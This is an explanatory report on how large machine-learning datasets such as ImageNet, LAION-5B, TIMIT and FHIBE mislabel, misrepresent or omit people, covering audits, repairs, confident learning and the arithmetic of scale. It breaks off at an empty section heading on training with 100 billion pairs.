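# Misclassification, misrepresentation and omission of people in large training datasets

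## How large datasets describe people, and three ways they go wrong

A training dataset is a collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. The examples may be photographs, voice recordings, passages of text or rows in a table, and many of them concern people. A label is a category, caption or score that is attached to an example and that the model learns to reproduce. Large datasets tend to describe people badly in three ways: some people carry wrong labels, some groups appear in proportions or roles that differ from those in the world, and some people are missing. Researchers broadly agree that all three happen, but disagree about whether anyone can guarantee that a dataset of hundreds of millions of examples describes people accurately, and about what "accurately" would mean.

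### How a model uses its examples

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) compares a model to a very complex formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this across the whole dataset, usually many times. After training, the numbers are fixed, and the formula turns a new photograph into a prediction.

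Suppose the dataset contains ten thousand photographs labeled "nurse". The model will return "nurse" for new photographs that resemble them, but the resemblance may come from a uniform, a hospital corridor, or the person being a woman, as most people in the original photographs were. The procedure does not separate the features that make somebody a nurse from those that just happen to appear in the photographs.

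Models that generate text or images learn in the same way. For a language model, the label of a passage is the word that comes next. An image generator trains on captioned pictures and learns to produce pictures that fit a caption, so a request for "a nurse" produces a picture based on the patterns that appeared with that word in the training data. Neither process includes a step that checks a label against the person it describes.

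### Labels from a fixed list

The older way to get labels is to draw up a list of categories and pay people to sort images into them. The best-known result is ImageNet, built to train models that recognise objects. Its categories come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms. ImageNet aimed for an average of 1,000 human-checked images per set, and its site lists 14,197,122 images under 21,841 sets.

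*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that included two of ImageNet's original builders, describes three steps in building ImageNet. The builders took their concepts from WordNet. For each concept, they queried several image search engines, using related terms and translations to widen the search. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter the results. Each worker received a concept, its definition and a batch of candidate images, and clicked on the images that contained the concept. An image entered the dataset once enough workers agreed. The textbook chapter *Datasets* puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries, over several years.

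A worker looked at every image, which is a real safeguard. But the list of headings came from WordNet and was set before the photographs were collected, so a person could appear in ImageNet only under one of those headings. Workers could accept or reject the heading but could not propose a better one.

### One photograph on its way into a scraped dataset

Web-scale datasets contain hundreds of millions of examples or more, gathered from the web by software. People cannot look at billions of images one by one, so the builders of these datasets use the text beside each image as its label. Usually this is alt-text, a line in a web page's code that stands in for the image when a browser cannot show it or when a blind visitor uses a screen reader. Two of the largest open collections of this kind are LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs and is some 400 times the size of ImageNet (Schuhmann,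 Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*), and a pool of 12.8 billion pairs assembled for comparing ways of choosing data (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023, *DataComp*).

Photographing a nurse outside a rural clinic in a low-income country already loses some information about her. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) points out that a photograph is a flat, lower-resolution rendering of a scene, good or bad only in relation to a purpose. If the nurse is out of uniform, the photograph doesn't show her profession, and every later step has to rely on someone's statement of what it is.

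Someone must then post the picture online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are still offline. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside, and 79% among men and 74% among women. People who are offline can still appear in photographs that journalists, charities or tourists post, but then an outsider has chosen both the scene and the words.

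Next, a crawler has to find the page. LAION-5B and the DataComp pool both start from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived parts of the web since 2008. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts for a single two-week crawl, which is still only part of the web. The dataset builders extract each image's address and alt-text, and skip images that have no alt-text, which excludes many images. WebAIM (2025), which studies how usable websites are for people with disabilities, examined the home pages of the top million sites and found that 18.5% of their images had no alt-text. Of the images that had some, 13.4% had text such as "image", "blank" or a file name, or text that repeated nearby content. English home pages averaged about 40 accessibility errors of all kinds, and Korean ones about 86. WebAIM did not break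 down alt-text by language, but caption quality probably varies too.

An image listed in a dataset may fail to download. Gadre and colleagues began with about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download roughly 40 billion of them, and obtained 16.8 billion. They chose the 40 billion at random, but dead links and blocked downloads may not be spread evenly across countries or kinds of website.

Then come the filters. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues threw out images under 5 kilobytes and captions under five characters. The main cut used CLIP, a model from the company OpenAI that measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP has two parts, one of which turns the image into a list of numbers $u$ while the other turns the text into a list $v$. OpenAI trained both so that lists from true pairs point in similar directions and lists from mismatched pairs do not. The score is the cosine of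 the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the directions coincide. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, and this removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

A filter of this sort is useful because much alt-text is junk, but the score measures agreement with what CLIP learned from its own training data, 400 million pairs of images and English text that OpenAI never released. A true caption that gives the nurse's profession might well score lower than "woman in front of a building", because the picture doesn't show it. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP filtering discarded material relating to some groups more often than others.

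Gadre and colleagues also deleted about 19% of their downloads as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe, removed near-copies of their test images, and blurred every face that a detector found. In their pool, the nurse's face would be blurred, but her clothes, surroundings and caption would remain.

In ImageNet, labelling was a deliberate final step. In a scraped dataset, a person's label is whatever text was kept with the image, written when somebody built the web page. Hong and colleagues note that many site owners write alt-text to rank higher in searches, so a photo of a nurse could enter the dataset labelled "affordable health care near you".

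LAION-5B holds 2.32 billion image-text pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not detect. Chinese accounts for 6.3% of the multilingual part, or about 142 million pairs, one for every sixteen in English. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against deploying models trained on it without a careful study of their biases. Developers nevertheless used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. In December 2023 LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it down after an outside investigation identified images of child sexual abuse. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, holds about 5.5 billion pairs. The paper also cites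 an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in the original, so some of the people in it were counted several times.

### Misclassification, misrepresentation and omission

Misclassification means that a person or example in the dataset has the wrong label. Yang and colleagues ask whether anyone can tell from a photograph that a person is a philanthropist. An image search for the word will return some people who give money away and others who just look rich. Anyone wrongly labeled a philanthropist in the dataset is misclassified, and nobody can detect the error from the photograph alone.

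A group is misrepresented when it appears in a dataset in proportions or roles that differ from those in the world. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech from the late 1980s that became a standard test for speech recognition, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers of American English. The chapter *Datasets* reports that 70% of the speakers were men and 91.7% were White, while 26 speakers were Black and two were American Indian. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, which helped make the recordings, and this partly explains the figures.

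TIMIT also has a clear case of omission, where a group or situation is absent, or so rare that a model learns almost nothing about it. Its makers recorded a few people with foreign accents or marked differences in speech or hearing, but left those recordings off the disc they distributed. Most omissions are harder to spot, because someone searching a dataset such as LAION-5B can find a bad caption but not a photograph that was never taken.

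Wrong labels can come from random error or from label bias. In a random label error, such as a tired worker clicking on the wrong image, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the person's group. In label bias, wrong labels are more common for a particular group or tend to err in one direction for that group. Suppose annotators label 2,000 harmless messages, 1,000 from each of two communities, and wrongly mark 200 as offensive. If 100 of the mistakes fall on each community, the error is random in this sense. If 20 fall on one community and 180 on the other, it is label bias, and a model trained on the result will tend to treat the second community's way of writing as a sign of offence. The overall error rate is 10% in both cases, so a quality check that reports only that rate would not reveal the bias.

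The example is invented, but a similar pattern occurs in practice. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech detectors flagged text by African Americans as offensive more often than other text. Dataset builders use similar detectors to clean scraped data, so biased labels in one dataset can cause omissions in the next.

### Representative of what, and of whom

Critics of TIMIT would say it is not representative, and this debate relies heavily on that word. Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the word's history in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* and found several meanings that people routinely mix.

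"Representative" can mean four things. The first is a miniature of the population. In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen sample could be an "approximate miniature" of the whole, with every group in its true proportion. The second is a typical case. Helen and Robert Lynd's *Middletown* (1929) presented Muncie, Indiana, as an ordinary American town, but left its Black residents out of the results. The third is coverage, or having enough examples of each group to learn from, whatever its share of the population. The fourth comes from politics, where a representative stands in for others without necessarily resembling them. From 1862, an American farming magazine gathered crop estimates from local men whom readers selected because they were better at estimating than their neighbours.

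Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" "can rarely stand alone". Bergman and colleagues turn this into a working rule of asking what a dataset should represent, and which people. Their example is a model that detects hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of Portuguese from the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, because Brazil has the most speakers and produces the most text. But "bicha" is a slur in Brazil and an ordinary word for a queue in Portugal. How much text the model needs from Portugal, Angola or Mozambique depends on how differently people there use the language, and population size is a poor guide to that.

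The miniature and coverage conflict for a purely arithmetic reason. Suppose a population has three groups that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of it, and a dataset contains 30,000 photographs, each of a different person.

| Group | Share of population | Photographs, proportional shares | Photographs, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 9% | 2,700 | 10,000 |
| C | 1% | 300 | 10,000 |

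In a dataset of $N$ examples and $k$ groups, a group with population share $p$ gets $Np$ examples under proportional shares and $N/k$ under equal coverage. The two agree for every group only if all the groups make up equal shares of the population, so otherwise the builder has to choose between them.

A weaker requirement is that the dataset contain a minimum number of examples of each group. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 examples of a group to work tolerably for its members (the real number varies from task to task). The proportional dataset then has too few examples of group C, but a proportional dataset of 100,000 photographs would have enough. In general, the builder needs $N \ge 1{,}000/p$ photographs, where $p$ is the group's share of the population. For a group of one person in 100,000, that is 100 million. A large enough dataset can therefore include the minimum for every group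 while the shares stay as unequal as before, provided that the collection really draws people in proportion.

The choice affects testing as well. On a test set with population proportions, a model that failed for every member of group C and for nobody else would score 99%. Survey statisticians avoid part of the dilemma by deliberately sampling small groups more heavily and then weighting the answers to restore the true proportions. This works because they know each person's chance of selection, whereas nobody knows how likely the nurse's photograph was to end up in LAION-5B.

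### Four views

Yang and colleagues treat the faults as defects that people can find and repair, by removing bad categories and rebalancing the remaining images. Schuhmann and colleagues lean towards collecting more data, arguing that a larger and more multilingual dataset opens up research on languages that smaller ones barely contained. Critics of scale reply that a dataset should be no larger than its makers can document, because nobody can vouch for data that hasn't been examined. Ciston, who writes that there is "no perfect representation", comes closest to the view that people have no single correct label. On this view, every dataset records somebody's judgement about people and should make clear whose judgement it is.

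## The view that faults in a dataset can be found and repaired

People who hold this view treat a skewed or mislabelled dataset as the result of poor work. People chose its categories, search terms and filters, so the faulty choices can be found and corrected. The main evidence for this view is that researchers have measured particular faults, corrected some of them and, in a few cases, checked that the models had improved.

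### An audit of face analysis, and a retest

In 2018 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph of a face whether the person was a man or a woman. Developers compared such software on shared test sets called benchmarks. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) sorted the faces in two benchmarks by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience, so software could score well overall despite a high error rate on darker-skinned faces.

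Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It holds portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. They ran systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on it and reported the errors separately for each of the four groups. The highest error rate of any system was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by several attributes at once, and an average over all women or all darker-skinned people would have hidden part of that gap.

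Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The retest also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Their systems misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

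This is about the strongest evidence for repair available from a commercial setting. An outside test exposed a large gap, which shrank quickly at the companies the test had named. But this wasn't a controlled experiment. The retest measured only what the systems returned, so it can't separate the effect of better training data from that of other changes the companies made, and by 2018 they knew which benchmark their critics were using. The improvement does show that the original gap was not the best the technology could do.

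### Repairing ImageNet's categories for people

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the products only from outside, but Yang and colleagues could examine the dataset itself. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full version has 2,832 categories of people, which contain about 8.3% of its images. Those categories came from WordNet, which contains slurs. ImageNet's builders had deleted the categories that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many other offensive categories remained.

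Twelve graduate students from four countries, all in one university department, went through the list again. Their instructions were to mark a category as unsafe if it was offensive, meaning a slur or profanity, or sensitive, meaning it could offend when applied wrongly. Sensitive categories included religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, as well as labels such as "thief". The students were also to reject any category they were unsure about. They rejected 1,593 categories.

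Crowd workers rated the words for the remaining 1,239 categories by how easily each brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Each category received 8.8 ratings on average. To catch careless workers, Yang and colleagues mixed in 20 words with obvious answers and threw out all the ratings of anyone who did badly on them. Only 158 categories averaged 4 or more, and Yang and colleagues recommend these for training.

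| Stage of the repair | Categories of people | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe categories removed | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Categories that are hard to picture also removed | 158 | 133,697 |

So the repair is mostly deletion, which removes about 89% of the images in these categories. Deleting "philanthropist" stops people from being misclassified as philanthropists. But the categories for epidemiologists and piano makers failed the same test, and deleting them leaves a model with no examples of either to learn from.

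"Nurse" passed easily. It was one of the 20 words with an obvious answer, in its case 5. But a word can call up a vivid picture because people share a stereotype of it, and the rating doesn't distinguish such a word from a category that can really be identified from a photograph. Yang and colleagues noticed the problem in their own results. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing visible separates a daughter from any other girl or woman. Unfamiliar words scored low whatever they meant. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. A category could also pass even though its images were skewed. The images for "mother" mostly show women holding children, because search engines return those pictures.

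Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy could serve as a better check on which categories make sense, using 143 categories with 1,000 images each. The model got 63.8% right on categories that people found easy to picture and 53.0% on the others, and its accuracy correlated only weakly with how easy a category was to picture ($r = 0.23$). A model can evidently do very well even on a badly flawed category. One of its best results, 89%, was for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. The images in that category were largely of ancient objects, some with no person in them, and were easy to tell apart from photographs of people.

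The last part of the repair concerned misrepresentation. Workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 13,900 images, 100 from each of 139 categories. On average, 6.2% of the images in a category carried the label for dark skin. The figure was 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player". It was 51.9% for "first lady", because most of those images show Michelle Obama.

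Yang and colleagues designed a web tool in which a user picks a target mix for a category, such as equal numbers of men and women, and the tool removes images of the over-represented group to reach it. They estimated that it could balance gender in 131 categories, skin colour in 117 and age in 81. It handles one attribute at a time, because balancing two at once leaves too few images. A user who wants equal error rates may prefer equal numbers, while one studying an occupation may want the shares in the census. More careful work on the dataset doesn't resolve this recurring conflict between coverage and a miniature of the population.

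The researchers wrote that at each stage "we discovered deeper issues that remain unaddressed". Collecting more images of under-represented people seemed impractical because the same search engines would return results with the same skew. They kept the workers' labels for individual images private because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress the person pictured, so outsiders can't use those labels to measure a model's errors for each group. They had not dealt with the people who appear by chance in pictures of pets, sports or household objects. Because ideas of what is offensive change, they called the remaining categories only temporarily safe and planned to let visitors to the site report more offensive ones.

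A defender of repair can fairly reply that these are specific, describable tasks, and that a second team could do most of them. It is harder to defend having twelve students decide what counts as offensive for a dataset used all over the world, since nothing in the procedure shows that another twelve would have made the same judgments.

### Finding wrong labels without rereading them all

Twelve people can read 2,832 category names, but they could not easily recheck 14 million images by hand, so repair at that size needs a way to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in full in *Confident Learning*. It trains a model on the existing labels and then looks for examples where the model's predictions strongly conflict with the label.

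The program begins with cross-validation. It divides the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, then repeats this for each of the other parts. Every example then has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Without this step, a model could memorise a wrong label and predict it with complete confidence.

Suppose a tiny dataset has eight photographs, four labelled "fox" and four labelled "dog", and cross-validation gives these probabilities:

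| Photograph | Label | Probability of fox | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fox | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | fox | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | fox | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | fox | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| E | dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| F | dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| G | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| H | dog | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The method next sets a threshold for each category. Write $X_j$ for the set of examples labelled $j$, and $\hat p(j;x)$ for the predicted probability that example $x$ belongs to $j$. The threshold is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the examples already labelled $j$:

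$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

Here $t_{\text{fox}}=(0.9+0.8+0.8+0.1)/4=0.65$ and $t_{\text{dog}}=(0.9+0.9+0.8+0.4)/4=0.75$. Each category needs its own threshold because models tend to be overconfident about some categories and underconfident about others, and a single threshold would attribute too many errors to the categories where the model is overconfident.

Then comes the counting. An example counts as a probable dog if its probability of being a dog reaches the dog threshold, whatever its label. If an example reaches several thresholds, it goes to the category with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out. The results form a matrix with the given labels in the rows and the probable true categories in the columns:

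| | Probably fox | Probably dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fox | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled dog | 0 | 3 |

Photograph D is labelled "fox" but falls in the dog column. Photograph H is left out because its fox probability, 0.6, and its dog probability, 0.4, are both below the thresholds for those classes. A cruder method that treated the model's most probable class as the true one would have marked H as an error too.

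To turn the counts into an error rate, the method scales each row so that it adds up to the number of photographs with that label. The second row becomes 0 and 4, and the estimated error rate is one photograph in eight, or 12.5%. The method then ranks the photographs, from lowest to highest, by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the best alternative. D comes first at −0.8 and H second at −0.2, while the rest are positive. Because the estimate is one error, only D goes to a person, who decides whether its label is wrong.

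Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the counting step finds all the wrong labels and no others, even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat off. Two of these conditions matter a great deal for data about people. The first is that every example has one true category. Critics of labelling people deny this for many of the categories in use. The second is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category, so that every fox is equally likely to be labelled a dog.

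Label bias breaks the second condition because the risk of a wrong label then depends on the group a person belongs to. A model trained on the labels may learn that pattern and predict many of the same wrong labels. Confident learning would then have few disagreements to detect, so it is likely to work worst on the most unfair errors.

This method finds many wrong labels in ordinary benchmarks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, using a random sample of the flagged examples for the two largest sets, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. By this count, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across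 the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% in QuickDraw (quick sketches).

The workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or about 6%, of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set. A little under half of these errors (1,428) had a simple correction, because a majority of workers agreed on the replacement label that the method had proposed. In the other cases, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers couldn't agree.

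The 6% is also a low estimate. In a follow-up, experts examined both flagged and unflagged images, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged labels, which puts the total for ImageNet nearer 20%. A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as an unflagged one, so the method is useful for deciding which images to check first, but it estimates the number of errors poorly.

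Northcutt and colleagues also tested how label errors affect comparisons between models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models over the whole test set. It did change the ranking on the images whose labels had been wrong and had an agreed correction, because the large models were reproducing the mistakes. On these images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first.

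None of the 34 models had trained on these images, so the larger ones must have learned the patterns of mislabelling from somewhere else. The source may be the training set, which the same procedure had produced, or years of tuning new designs against the same test labels. Northcutt and colleagues left the cause open. The comparison also probably favours models whose predictions resemble those of ResNet-50, a mid-sized model, because its predictions were used to pick out the suspect images and propose the new labels. Even so, the result supports repairing datasets rather than hoping that bigger models will make repair unnecessary, since a larger model can learn a regular mistake more thoroughly than a small one.

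### An audit in which the method missed most of the errors

The clearest check on confident learning comes from RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages that tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its labels describe documents, so the check applies to datasets of people only by analogy. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that a team of seven undergraduate volunteers inspected every page over about two years. The project's lead reviewed each label that a volunteer had rejected or been unsure about. The team found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

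Larson and Leach then checked confident learning against an almost complete answer key by running it with eleven different models on the 40,000 pages of the test set. Depending on the model, it estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of the labels were wrong. The full review had put the figure at 11.8%, or 10.8% without the labels that reviewers remained unsure about. The pages that the method flagged contained between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels.

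The most accurate of the eleven models gave the lowest estimate and found the smallest share of the errors, because many of the errors followed a pattern that a model could learn. Nobody had ever published definitions of the 16 categories, and the people who first sorted the documents drew some boundaries badly. Nearly a third of the "letter" labels were wrong, and 84% of the mislabelled pages that the reviewers could relabel were memos. The method detects errors only where a model's predictions differ from the labels. With thousands of memos filed as letters, a good model learns to label some memos as letters too, and the better it learns this, the fewer of these errors the method finds.

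The same thing could easily happen with people. If annotators had regularly labelled women doctors as nurses, a model trained on those labels would tend to make the same mistake. Finding the error would take somebody who knew the women's actual jobs.

About half of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP were on pages that fit none of the 16 categories. Relabelling within the list could not fix these errors, because the list was at fault, as it had been in ImageNet. The reviewers also had to write the missing category definitions before they could call any label wrong. In a test of 1,500 pages, their agreement was substantial but well short of complete (0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

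Yet the audit also gives the repair view some support. In an earlier study by the same group, people read 16,000 training pages, 1,000 from each category, and put the error rate at 8.1%, with another 1.7% of pages having more than one valid label. The full review of the training pages later found 9.0% and 1.5%, so reading one page in twenty had given almost the right rates. A careful sample can therefore show with fairly little work how bad a dataset is, though it leaves errors in the unread pages uncorrected. When Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on a version with all the faults they had identified corrected, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. That version also removed duplicates and tell-tale identification codes, so the corrected labels account for only part of the gain.

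### Asking the people in the photographs

Workers in the ImageNet repair guessed strangers' gender and age, and confident learning infers labels from other labels. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) avoids much of this guesswork because its makers asked the people in the images about themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues built it at Sony AI and describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, all of whom signed consent forms. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images where it can.

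The participants themselves reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hair, pose and surroundings. Annotators added only what was visible in the picture, such as the outline of the body and the position of the face. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked every image by hand.

FHIBE is a test set, and its terms forbid training on it except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias. Like the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, it exposes faults that others must then repair, but it is far more detailed and covers many more tasks.

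FHIBE's labels are so detailed that many of the groups they define contain few images. Five age groups, six pronoun categories, 20 ancestry regions and six skin tones make 3,600 possible combinations. FHIBE has at least one image for 1,234 of these intersectional groups. The largest has 1,129 images and the median is 9. In a group of nine images, a single mistake changes the measured error rate by 11 percentage points, so results for groups this small can suggest where to look but can't establish much alone. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups on which models did best and worst, they considered only groups with at least ten people, which probably excluded most of the 1,234.

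They tested models on eight narrow tasks, among them finding faces, tracing the outlines of bodies and checking whether two photographs show the same person. Models most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They most often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on men with fairly light skin and African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did worst on men with somewhat darker skin and European ancestry. (FHIBE records pronouns, so "men" here means people who use "he".)

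The best case for repair in FHIBE comes from the annotations, which also let the team look for causes. Face detectors did worse on men than on women, and for RetinaFace one reason was baldness, whereas women with no visible hair were usually wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. Software that labels the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white facial hair badly. Software that matches faces did worse on women, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to women's more varied hairstyles. They point out that a developer who knows this could make the software less sensitive to hairstyle. Without that knowledge, the obvious remedy would be to collect more photographs of women, which may not address the cause and puts more people under observation.

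FHIBE also helped to explain why two benchmarks gave conflicting results for software that detects people. The software performed better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but better on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older benchmark made without its subjects' consent. Much of the difference depended on how much of the body was visible. For one widely used detector, the team found no statistically significant difference by skin tone when it compared only images showing most of the body. Without annotations of body visibility, a developer could have tried to fix the wrong problem.

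The team also tested two general-purpose models. One was CLIP, the type of model used to filter image-text pairs for LAION-5B. Given a choice of descriptions, CLIP picked a gender-neutral one with probability 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she", as if men were the default. It often got gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. It was also more likely to call a scene rural when the person in it was of African or Asian ancestry. If a filter has these biases, they may affect which captions it accepts, though Xiang and colleagues did not test that.

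The other model, BLIP-2, answers questions about images. When asked why a person was likeable, it often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". When asked what people did for a living, it sometimes gave an ordinary job and sometimes "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", and these answers varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry. When the question was worded as if the person had committed a crime, toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and men. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so these results describe an earlier generation of models.

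### What careful collection cost, and whom it missed

Xiang and colleagues published their costs, which dataset builders seldom do. They bought 28,703 images from three suppliers for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost around $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 for each of the 10,318 images they kept. This excludes the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time at various points over two to three years. For comparison, they cite GeoDE, a set of photographs that doesn't feature people, which cost $1.08 an image, excluding researchers' time.

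The team spent much of the money on images it couldn't use. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for failing to meet the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the person who sent the image wasn't the person in it. Suppliers paid more for images of people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pose as them using pictures from the web. The suspicious images showed older people and lighter-skinned people more often than the rest did, so removing them reduced the risk of fraudulent images but made the dataset less balanced.

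Some fraud probably remains. After these checks, the team randomly chose 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and searched by hand for their photographs online. It found photographs of 14 people and estimated that about 3.5% of the people were suspect, give or take 1.7 percentage points. It removed the 14, but couldn't search as thoroughly for everyone else.

Sony planned to spread the images in its dataset about evenly over 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) acknowledge that the dataset fell short of this in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, which describes how Sony made it. Younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented, while older and lighter-skinned people are under-represented. Suppliers recruited only in English and gave each participant a short language test. They could not recruit children, or residents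 of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, or of California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Hutiri and Hoag also note that nobody can verify the ages and pronouns that people reported.

These rules determined who could appear in the dataset. Some 44.7% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, a far larger share than in any of the five datasets the team compared it with by region. Lower-middle-income countries supply 71.5% of the images, and low-income countries supply 0.3%. The nurse outside her rural clinic would probably be missing from this dataset too, unless she spoke English, had a recent phone and belonged to a supplier's pool of workers.

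The pictures are also less varied than scraped ones. People tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera, with most of the body in view. On a measure of visual variety, where higher means more varied, FHIBE scores 69.6, compared with 86.2 to 151.2 for three datasets made without their subjects' consent and 28.7 and 41.9 for two earlier datasets made with consent. Models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets in many of the tasks, probably because the pictures are easier. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model will perform on people half-hidden in a crowd.

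Xiang and colleagues argue that FHIBE proves a test set can be collected carefully, and they hope that others can now do it more cheaply. They also write that further research is needed on collecting images this way at the scale required for training, which for some models means billions of images.

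## The view that larger web collections cover more people

FHIBE cost about $74 an image, so nobody is likely to build a dataset like it with billions of pictures. People who favour larger collections also argue that careful collectors find only the people they think to look for. They think many people, places and languages appear so rarely online that only an enormous, lightly filtered collection holds enough examples of them to learn from. They aim for coverage and don't claim that each group will appear in its true proportion.

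### The arithmetic of rare things

Suppose a regional festival costume appears in one of every ten million image-text pairs on the web, a share of $p = 10^{-7}$. In a random sample of $N$ pairs, the expected number that show the costume is $Np$, and the chance that none do is $(1-p)^N$, which is very close to $e^{-Np}$.

| Number of pairs | Expected pairs with the costume | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
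| 1 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 14 million (the size of ImageNet) | 1.4 | 25% |
| 400 million (the size of CLIP's training set) | 40 | almost zero |
| 5.85 billion (the size of LAION-5B) | 585 | almost zero |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | almost zero |

With the minimum of 1,000 examples assumed earlier, the dataset has to hold 10 billion pairs. Collecting 1,000 pictures of this particular costume directly would be far easier, but a large crawl also picks up many other rare things that nobody has thought to list.

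The share $p$ is a share of the web and may differ greatly from the share in the world. If nobody has posted a picture of the nurse's clinic, $p$ is zero and increasing $N$ does not help. Copies also inflate the count, so the 585 pairs in LAION-5B may come from far fewer photographs.

### Training on 100 billion pairs

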